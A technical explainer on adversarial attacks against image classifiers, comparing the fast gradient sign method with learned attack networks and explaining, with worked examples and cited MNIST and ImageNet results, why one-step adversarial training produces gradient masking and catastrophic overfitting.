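# Why fast gradient sign attacks fail against hardened classifiers, and how well learned attack networks do against the same classifiers

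## The two attacks and what it means to harden a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and found examples using a slow numerical search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a one-line formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM was fast enough to run during training, and a classifier trained on the examples it produced soon resisted the attack.

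That resistance can be misleading. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) hardened classifiers against FGSM, then trained a second neural network, an attack network, to fool them. It raised the classifiers' error on handwritten digits to between 50% and 100%. The attack network may learn something that a formula cannot express, or it may do better simply because its training involves far more optimisation than FGSM's single step.

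### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier takes an image and computes a score for each possible class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable class. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

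Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, or weights, to reduce the loss. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, can compute this gradient too.

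The computation requires the classifier's weights, and an attack that uses full knowledge of them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can compute an adversarial example on a different classifier and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) treats security against white-box attacks as the stronger requirement, since the defender can't rely on secrecy.

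The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise they could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change, though all of them may change at once. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's output should not depend on changes that small. Budgets for handwritten digits are far larger, and the justification for them is that each pixel is roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digit. But *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image uniformly grey and defeat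 any classifier.

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the usual split as 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels (784 in all). Test error is the share of the test images the classifier gets wrong. Ordinary networks get about 1% of clean digits wrong, so a high test error under attack is due almost entirely to the attack rather than the difficulty of the task.

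### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM follows from one assumption: near the image, the loss is linear. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, g for the gradient of the loss L at x, and δ for the change the attacker makes. Then, for n pixels,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each pixel contributes its own term, and the limit on one pixel does not depend on what happens to the others, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, in which case it equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives the attack:

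x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the loss is linear, no other change within the budget can raise it more.

A three-pixel image shows the arithmetic. Let the pixels be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and let a classifier separate 3s from 7s by the score

s = 0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.1

with "7" as the output when s is positive and "3" otherwise. The image is a 3. Its score is 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.10, so the classifier is right. For a 3 the loss rises with s, and the gradient therefore has the same signs as the weights: plus, minus, plus. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The score becomes 0.24 − 0.18 + 0.06 − 0.1 = 0.02, and the output flips to "7".

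A step along the gradient itself would have failed here. If the step is scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, it changes the pixels by 0.1, −0.0375 and 0.0125, and the score only reaches −0.0075. Taking the sign changes every pixel by the full 0.1, even one with little influence on the score.

The score moved by 0.12, which is the budget (0.1) times the average size of a weight (0.4) times the number of pixels (3). Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this product as εmn. The budget doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so larger images allow a larger shift. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, the score would move by 0.1 × 0.4 × 784, or about 31. Random noise of the same strength does much less because most of its contributions cancel. If every weight had size 0.4, adding or subtracting 0.1 at random from each pixel would typically shift the score by 0.1 × 0.4 × √784, or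 about 1.1, which is 28 times smaller. The attack is somewhat weaker on real digits because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a black background pixel cannot get any darker.

For logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation allowed, even though the loss is nonlinear. This is because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score and always rises as that score moves away from the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

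Deep networks are not linear, and the reason FGSM works on them is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose almost linear components because they make networks easier to train, and that this also makes the networks easy to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise on piecewise linear networks, a type that includes many modern networks and is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The line from a clean image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, often more than a line in a random direction did. This contradicts the strict version of the linear account, but it does not show how much the slope changes from piece to piece. The line can cross many creases while the loss keeps rising in roughly the direction the gradient indicated, and on undefended networks this appears to happen often enough for FGSM to work. Training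 on FGSM images can cause gradient masking, in which the gradient at the image no longer points to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

### Training against the worst case

To harden a classifier is to train it to resist some attack. The main method is adversarial training: attack the training images, keep their correct labels, and train on the result. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. With θ for the classifier's weights, the defender seeks

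min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over all changes within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. The order matters. Because the maximum sits inside, the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to whatever weights the defender has picked, as in the white-box setting. If the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss is small for every permitted change to it, including changes found by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

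The difficulty is computing that maximum. For a network of useful size, an exact solution for every training image would take far too long, so the defender substitutes an attack. FGSM approximates the inner maximum with one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many smaller ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ), x − ε, x + ε )

Here gᵗ is the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ, α is the step size, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within that range. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the clean image. Because the iterated attack recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

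In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) justify training on attacked images mathematically, using Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case image. Training can therefore find the worst-case images for each batch and then update the weights as usual. Deep networks do not meet the conditions, and no practical attack is certain to find the true maximum loss. According to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the procedure works better in practice the closer the attack comes to that maximum.

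The choice of attack matters a good deal because any attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Another change within the budget may produce a larger loss than the one the attack found. A low loss on FGSM images could mean that no damaging change exists or that FGSM missed one, so "hardened" means little unless the attack is named. *SORA* (2026) describes an extreme case, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to FGSM climbs rapidly while robustness to PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

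Training a classifier against the stronger attack tends to protect it from the weaker one too. In the tutorial chapter, a small MNIST network trained against 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1 has an error of 2.8% under that attack, compared with 71% for the same design after ordinary training. Its error under FGSM is 2.6%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls PGD training the de facto standard. One-step training is still used because it takes less computation: FGSM needs one gradient computation per image, while a 40-step attack needs 40. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the computation PGD requires as the reason for continuing work on faster methods.

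### The first result on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first adversarial training with FGSM in the same 2014 paper that introduced the attack. They used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. They recomputed the FGSM images throughout training so that these always targeted the current weights. At ε = 0.25, this kind of network had an error of 89.4% on FGSM images after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Networks trained with random noise of the same size instead still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

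The remaining 17.9% error is high for a task on which clean error is below 1%, and the network made these mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4%. FGSM images computed on the original, undefended network produced an error of 19.6% on the hardened one, so the attack did slightly better without access to the hardened network. The gap is small and comes from one pair of networks, so it is weak evidence, but Tramèr and colleagues later cited it as an early hint that classifiers trained this way might remain vulnerable to transfer attacks.

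### The attack network

FGSM is a fixed formula with nothing to fit, but it needs a fresh gradient from the classifier for every image it attacks. An attack network has its own weights and turns a clean image into an altered one within the same budget. To fit the network, the attacker holds one classifier fixed and adjusts the network's weights, by repeated gradient steps over the training images, to make that classifier's loss as high as possible. After that, attacking a new image takes a single forward pass through the network and no gradient. Hamm and Mehra call their version AttNet, and they fit a separate one to each classifier they attack. Because the optimisation happens before the attack, a comparison with FGSM that counts only the computation per test image leaves it out.

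### Two pixel scales

Goodfellow et al., Mądry et al. and Tramèr et al. scale MNIST pixels from 0 to 1. Hamm and Mehra scale theirs from −1 to 1 and write the budget as η. Their range is twice as wide, so the same change in brightness is twice as large numerically, and η = 2ε. The FGSM formula is the same on both scales, because rescaling the pixels changes the size of the gradient but not its signs. The table below converts Hamm and Mehra's four MNIST budgets. Its last column gives the change in the grey levels of an 8-bit image, which run from 0 to 255.

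| η (pixels from −1 to 1) | ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | Grey levels, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 51 |

The conversion matters when comparing results. Mądry and colleagues' ε = 0.3 corresponds to η = 0.6 on the wider scale, twice the budget that Hamm and Mehra label 0.3. The 2014 experiment's ε = 0.25 corresponds to η = 0.5, which is also more than Hamm and Mehra allowed in any of their attacks on MNIST.

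## Theory: how a classifier can defeat a one-step attack without becoming robust

A defender who trains on FGSM images replaces the inner maximum of the worst-case objective with the loss at a single point. With x′ for the FGSM version of an image x, training minimises

average over images x with labels y, of L(θ, x′, y)

FGSM computes x′ from the classifier's gradient, so every change in the weights θ also changes the attack. The average can fall because the classifier has become more robust or because the attack has become weaker.

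### Robust and degenerate minima

Tramèr and colleagues made this argument precise. For a sufficiently flexible classifier, they noted, the objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. At a robust minimum, no permitted change produces a high loss:

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

At what they call a degenerate minimum, damaging changes exist and FGSM misses them:

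L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The symbol ≪ means "is much smaller than". The left-hand side must still be close to zero, or these weights would not minimise the objective. The linear approximation behind FGSM fits the loss so badly here that the formula produces a harmless change.

The maximum on the right-hand side does not appear in the training objective. Two classifiers with the same loss on FGSM images therefore have the same training loss, even if one is robust to the other permitted changes and the other is not. Mixing in clean images, as Goodfellow and colleagues and Hamm and Mehra did, constrains the loss at only one more point per image. Logistic regression avoids this problem because FGSM always finds the worst permitted change, but a deep network's loss surface can curve so that FGSM misses it.

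At a degenerate minimum, FGSM produces weak images that fool even undefended classifiers less often, as Tramèr and colleagues found when they transferred the images to other classifiers. With ordinary overfitting, the classifier would merely have memorised what FGSM images look like, and the images would still fool other classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

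### A one-pixel example

Suppose that an attacker may change one pixel by up to ε = 0.3. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. Let the margin depend on the change δ as

m(δ) = 1 + δ − 100δ³

On the clean image, the margin and its slope are both 1. Lowering the pixel therefore appears to reduce the margin, so FGSM lowers the pixel by the full 0.3. The cubic term is negligible near zero but dominates at that distance, as the table shows. The losses are for the two-class case, where the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

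| δ | Margin predicted by the slope at zero | Actual margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (FGSM) | 0.70 | 3.40 | 0.03 |
| −0.058 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0 (clean image) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.231 | 1.23 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | −1.40 | 1.62 |

FGSM leaves the classifier right and more confident than before. Raising the pixel by the same amount would have made it wrong.

Taking smaller steps from the clean image does not help. The slope of the margin is 1 − 300δ², which is zero at δ = ±0.058. An attack that starts at zero and follows the slope downward moves left and stops at −0.058, where a small move in either direction raises the margin. A random start succeeds if it lands above 0.058, because the margin falls from there all the way to δ = 0.3. From any other point, the attack ends up at −0.058. The interval above 0.058 covers 0.242 of a range 0.6 wide, so a single random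 start succeeds about 40% of the time. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one succeeds about 99% of the time.

In this example the clean image has a loss of 0.31, so training that included clean images would still have something to improve. A different pair of curves removes that clue:

- Robust classifier: m(δ) = 3.7 + δ
- Degenerate classifier: m(δ) = 3.7 + δ − 100δ²(δ + 0.3)

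Both classifiers have a margin of 3.7 and a slope of 1 at the clean image. FGSM lowers the pixel by 0.3 in both cases, which reduces both margins to 3.4. The training loss is therefore the same for both, whether or not it includes clean images. But the robust classifier's margin never falls below 3.4 within the budget, while the degenerate classifier's margin is −1.4 at δ = 0.3.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves. In the table, obscurity to FGSM is 1.62 − 0.03 = 1.59. Obscurity to PGD with ten random starts is almost zero, so obscurity depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity, and obscurity can be as large as the apparent robustness. One defence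 in the paper, which denoises images with a network before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one.

### How a real network gets there

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the training loss changes little when a network loses its robustness. Pan trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and saved the weights every 100 batches during catastrophic overfitting. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

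Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Pan could therefore test networks along the straight line from the robust average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the FGSM images at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while robustness to 10-step PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its value. Because the loss is nearly flat in this direction, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back. The measurement covers only one type of network and one direction per pair of weights, but it is close to a direct observation of what Tramèr and colleagues' argument implies.

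A flat loss explains why the weights don't return after drifting, but not why they drift in the first place. Random noise in training is probably not enough to explain it, because Pan found that the drift under plain FGSM training had a consistent bias that eventually shifted the average too. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a shortcut that is one possible cause. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and a classifier can learn to infer the label from it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a related idea, treating the perturbation as a trigger like the patterns that attackers plant in training data to make a classifier output a chosen class.

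The shortcut may contribute, but it does not seem to be necessary. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues computed the FGSM images from the class the network predicted, so the images carried no information about the true label beyond that prediction. Most of their networks still ended up with misleading gradients. Pan's collapsed weights also had no lower training loss than the robust averaged weights, which counts against any account in which the shortcut brings a large gain. However, averaging often lowers the loss by itself, which may have affected this comparison.

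### Gradient masking and its forms

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the input does not change the output, so there is no gradient to follow. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the weakness of such defences with a thought experiment in which an ordinary classifier that outputs probabilities is changed to output only the name of the most likely class. The gradient disappears, so the attacker has fewer clues about where the errors are, but the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong before.

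An attacker can recover useful gradient information by training a substitute network. In Papernot and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends images to the target classifier, trains the substitute to reproduce the labels it returns, and runs FGSM on the substitute. They tested this on an MNIST classifier that they had trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.15. With an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 10% of images when computed directly on the classifier and on 39% when computed on the substitute. Some loss of robustness was to be expected because the attack budget was twice the training budget. But both attacks had the same budget, so the gap between them suggests that the classifier's own gradient was misleading.

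When they trained at ε = 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%, and they concluded that training on larger perturbations gives real protection against the substitute attack. Tramèr and colleagues later undermined that conclusion by finding masking in MNIST classifiers trained at the same ε.

According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a gradient can be useless because it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Each problem calls for a different attack.

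**Misleading gradients** are of ordinary size but point away from the changes that would fool the classifier, as in the one-pixel example. FGSM training appears to produce them. Tramèr and colleagues found that their hardened ImageNet classifier had larger gradients than an undefended one, so its loss surface was not simply flat. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) followed the gradient outwards from CIFAR-10 images and found that the loss of masked networks rose sharply and then dropped, as it does to the left of zero in the table. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree, so a classifier can be partly robust and partly masked.

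*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes masking that a network learns in training from masking that results from a defence's design, and calls the second kind "obfuscated gradients". For example, a defence might pass the image through an operation that has no derivative, which leaves the gradient missing or wrong. The paper's remedy is to run the real classifier forwards and use a smooth approximation of that operation only when computing the gradient.

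**Vanishing gradients** are too small to use. Athalye and colleagues found them in defences that feed a network's output back into its input many times, which can also make gradients explode. A very confident classifier can have the same problem because, as Pan notes, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. With two classes and a margin of m, the loss changes at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ) per unit of margin, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about two billionths at a margin of 20. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny but accurate. It fails when the entries are exactly zero or when rounding errors determine their signs.

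Gradients can vanish even in an undefended network. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) show this in *MUTEN* with an ordinary MNIST network and an image that it labels an 8 with 93% probability. They made copies of the network, altered 1% to 4% of the weights or neurons in each layer of the copies, and averaged the gradients over the copies and the original. This raised the success rate of standard attacks by up to 45 percentage points.

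**Random gradients** come from defences that randomise the image or the network each time they classify. A gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws, which recovers the direction that works on average.

They applied these remedies to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. From this work they drew up a list of warning signs:

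- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Transfer attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The one-pixel classifier shows the fourth sign, since a random value of δ fools it about 12% of the time and FGSM never does. The list can give reason to suspect a defence, but a defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. The list was published with a warning that it might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised others for treating it as conclusive. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) adds label smoothing as a source of masking outside the designed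 forms. This common technique trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class.

### What training an attack network changes

An attack network can get past a misleading gradient because it does not rely on the gradient at the clean image. Let v be the network's weights and z(x, v) the altered image it produces from x. Hamm and Mehra train the network to raise

F(v) = average over images x with labels y, of L(θ, z(x, v), y)

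by repeating the update v ← v + σ · ∂F/∂v, where σ is the step size. By the chain rule, each image contributes a product of two factors. One is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the altered image z(x, v), and the other is the rate at which the altered image changes with v. As v changes, z(x, v) moves through the budget, and the update uses the classifier's gradient at each place it reaches. If the early outputs happen to land beyond the misleading region, the gradient there already leads to the damage.

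PGD with random starts has the same advantage, because it also computes gradients at altered images. Unlike PGD, the attack network uses one set of weights for all images, so a direction that works on some images influences how the network alters the rest.

An extension of the one-pixel example shows when sharing weights across images helps an attack. Suppose that half of the images have the margin 1 + δ − 100δ³, as before, and the other half have the margin 1 − 2δ − 100δ³. For the new half, the slope at zero points in the right direction, so FGSM raises the pixel and brings the margin down to −2.3. FGSM still fails on the first half, so its error over all images is 50%. The simplest possible attack network has a single weight δ, which it adds to every image. Near zero, the slopes of the new half outweigh the misleading slopes of the first half, so the average loss rises steadily from δ =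 −0.3 to δ = 0.3. Training therefore reaches 0.3 from any starting point, and the classifier gets every image wrong. PGD would produce an error of about 70% with one random start per image and nearly 100% with ten.

In this example, learning from other images replaces extra search on each one. It works because the images share the real weakness but have different misleading slopes. If more than two-thirds of them had the misleading slope, the average would also mislead near zero, and the attack network would need a lucky start too. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), which covers networks trained to solve many related optimisation problems at once, says that such a network may excel where gradient search on a single problem does badly, because it can use information from the other problems. It also suggests that this kind of training works best when gradient search already succeeds.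 One network with a limited number of weights can't produce every possible perturbation, so an ideal search on each image would always do at least as well.

The attack network also has an advantage because it trains against a frozen classifier, which can't adapt to it. A degenerate minimum is possible only when the classifier's weights affect the attack during training. Training the two together removes the attacker's advantage, but Tramèr and colleagues warned that it would probably need careful tuning to avoid similar degenerate minima, in which one network overpowers the other. They preferred to train on adversarial images computed on other, fixed classifiers, because the new classifier can't influence how strong those images are.

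The attack network still depends on the classifier's gradients. If the gradient is zero at every altered image, the product in the chain rule is also zero and the network learns nothing. It could not be trained directly against Goodfellow and Papernot's classifier that outputs only class names. Very small gradients may even hinder it more than they hinder FGSM, because the plain update is proportional to the gradient's size. Many optimisers, however, rescale their steps to compensate. Random gradients should be less of an obstacle, since training averages over many of them.

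When gradients are useless, an attacker can estimate slopes from the classifier's outputs. Uesato and colleagues' attack does this by comparing the outputs at pairs of points a finite distance apart. On the original one-pixel classifier, the margins at δ = 0.2 and δ = −0.2 are 0.4 and 1.6, so the estimated slope is −1.2/0.4 = −3. This has the right sign, whereas the exact slope at zero is +1. AttNet does not estimate slopes this way, so when it succeeds against a classifier that resists FGSM, the classifier must have had useful gradients somewhere within the budget, even if the gradient at the clean image was misleading.

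## Measurements of the loss surface around hardened classifiers

### Label leaking

A network that was more accurate under attack than without it gave an early sign that one-step training could go wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean test photographs, 86.2% of FGSM images at a budget of 2 grey levels out of 255, and 88.7% at a budget of 8.

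The rise of 12 percentage points means that FGSM corrected the network's output on at least 12 of every 100 photographs, whereas an ineffective attack would have left accuracy about the same. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the rise to what they called label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the perturbation. They believe this works because a single step produces a simple and predictable pattern.

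The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues tried a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained on these images was 77.3% accurate on clean photographs and 72% to 73% accurate under the same attack. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with any attack that uses the correct label.

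Label leaking can explain little of the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had hardened in 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits, at ε = 0.3. FGSM still raised that classifier's error at every ε they listed, which hid the leaking.

Label leaking does not explain the whole gap between single-step and iterative attacks on ImageNet. The network trained against the least-likely-class attack, which does not leak the label, kept 73.9% accuracy under that attack at a budget of 16 grey levels. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same attack in small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

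### How close one step comes to the worst case

Tramèr and colleagues took three measurements on this same ImageNet network and on an undefended Inception v3 to find out why single-step attacks failed against the ImageNet network when multi-step attacks succeeded.

The first measurement was the loss from the one-step attack as a share of the highest loss within the budget. The loss from a many-step attack stood in for the true maximum, so the real share may be lower than reported. Over 1,000 test images, the share averaged 19% for the undefended network and 7% for the hardened one.

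The second was the cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.13 for the undefended network to 0.02 for the hardened one. Both values are above chance, since two random directions in an image of this size (about 268,000 numbers) would typically have a cosine of only about 0.002. The undefended network's gradient was therefore a rough guide to the many-step perturbation, and hardening made it a much weaker one.

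The third measurement was the average size of the gradient, which rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat. Plots showed that the loss curved sharply close to the clean image, where its slope did not match that of the wider surface.

An attack can succeed even when it reaches a low share of the maximum loss. The one-step attack reached 19% on the undefended network and still fooled it on 69.6% of images, because cross-entropy keeps rising long after the predicted class has changed. The evidence for masking is the fall in this share, together with the change in direction.

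The masking also varied from image to image, leaving the gradient nearly useless on most images but still very informative on a minority. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified images and looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. On the hardened network, at budgets of 10 grey levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others.

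### The random-step attack

If the misleading curvature lies close to the clean image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, and then spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step from the new point:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g′), where g′ is the gradient of the loss at x′

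Like FGSM, the attack needs one gradient. With α = ε/2, the setting used on ImageNet, each pixel either changes by the full ε or returns to its original value. If the loss were perfectly linear, the random step would contribute nothing on average, so the loss would rise by only half as much as under FGSM. When the random-step attack beats FGSM, the loss must therefore be far from linear near the image.

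On the one-pixel classifier with margin 1 + δ − 100δ³ and ε = 0.3, FGSM always lowers the pixel and fails. The attack that starts with a random step succeeds half of the time. If the random step raises the pixel by 0.15, the slope there is −5.75, so the second step raises it to 0.3 above its clean value, where the classifier is wrong. If the random step lowers the pixel by 0.15, the second step returns it to its clean value.

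On the hardened ImageNet network, the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. The random step also helped against undefended networks, but less. It raised the error of Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurements on MNIST with four architectures. A, B and C are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and D is a stack of fully connected layers. They hardened each with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using the network's predicted class instead of the correct label to avoid label leaking. The table gives the FGSM loss as a share of the best loss found, before and after hardening, followed by the hardened network's test error under three attacks. The transfer column gives the error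 under the most successful FGSM attack computed on an undefended network.

| Architecture | Share of best loss, before | Share of best loss, after | Error: FGSM | Error: random step | Error: best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B (with input dropout) | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
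| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Classifier A looks almost immune to FGSM, with an error rate of 2.2%. Adding the random step raises this to 14.8%, and an attack made without access to the classifier's weights raises it to 10.7%. Classifier C has an even higher error rate on transferred images, at 29.3%.

B is the exception. FGSM was slightly stronger against it than the random step and stronger than any transfer attack, as expected when the gradient is informative. B's design includes input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels from each image during training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these deletions make the training perturbations more varied. When they removed only the dropout layer, the error under the random step rose from 11.1% to 40.6%. The layer did little for A, C and D, however, and it slowed B's training.

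Tramèr and colleagues describe D as close to linear and therefore less prone to masking. The share of the best loss supports this, since it stayed higher for D than for any other network. But it still fell by two-thirds, and the random step nearly doubled D's error, so D's near-linearity seems to have limited the masking without preventing it.

The random-step attack uses no learning and computes no more gradients than FGSM, yet it increased the error of some hardened classifiers severalfold. An attack network could therefore gain as much just by computing gradients away from the clean image. These errors are not comparable with Hamm and Mehra's, since ε = 0.3 is larger than any budget they used on MNIST.

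Reducing gradient masking also does not necessarily make a network less vulnerable. When Tramèr and colleagues trained ImageNet networks partly on adversarial images computed from other, fixed networks, the one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the best loss, up from 7%. Two gradient steps again beat the random step. The gradients had become meaningful, but white-box attacks with a random step or many steps succeeded about as often as before.

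Training against the random-step attack did not solve the problem either. When Tramèr and colleagues trained architecture A this way on MNIST, its accuracy was more than 90% under the random-step attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

This result depended heavily on chance and on details of the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated the training with ten random seeds and got an average robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, of 34.6%. The standard deviation was 36.1 points, so some runs must have become fairly robust while others failed almost completely. They then allowed the random start to be any point within the budget and used a gradient step of the full size ε, clipping the result to the budget. Robust accuracy rose to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The full step alone did not help (26.5%), and the new start alone gave 72.9%.

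### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues measured networks after training. Later researchers tracked similar quantities during training and found that masking can appear suddenly, in the collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an 18-layer network through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They introduced a measure called gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

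average over x and η of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget. The measure needs only two gradients per image, and no many-step attack.

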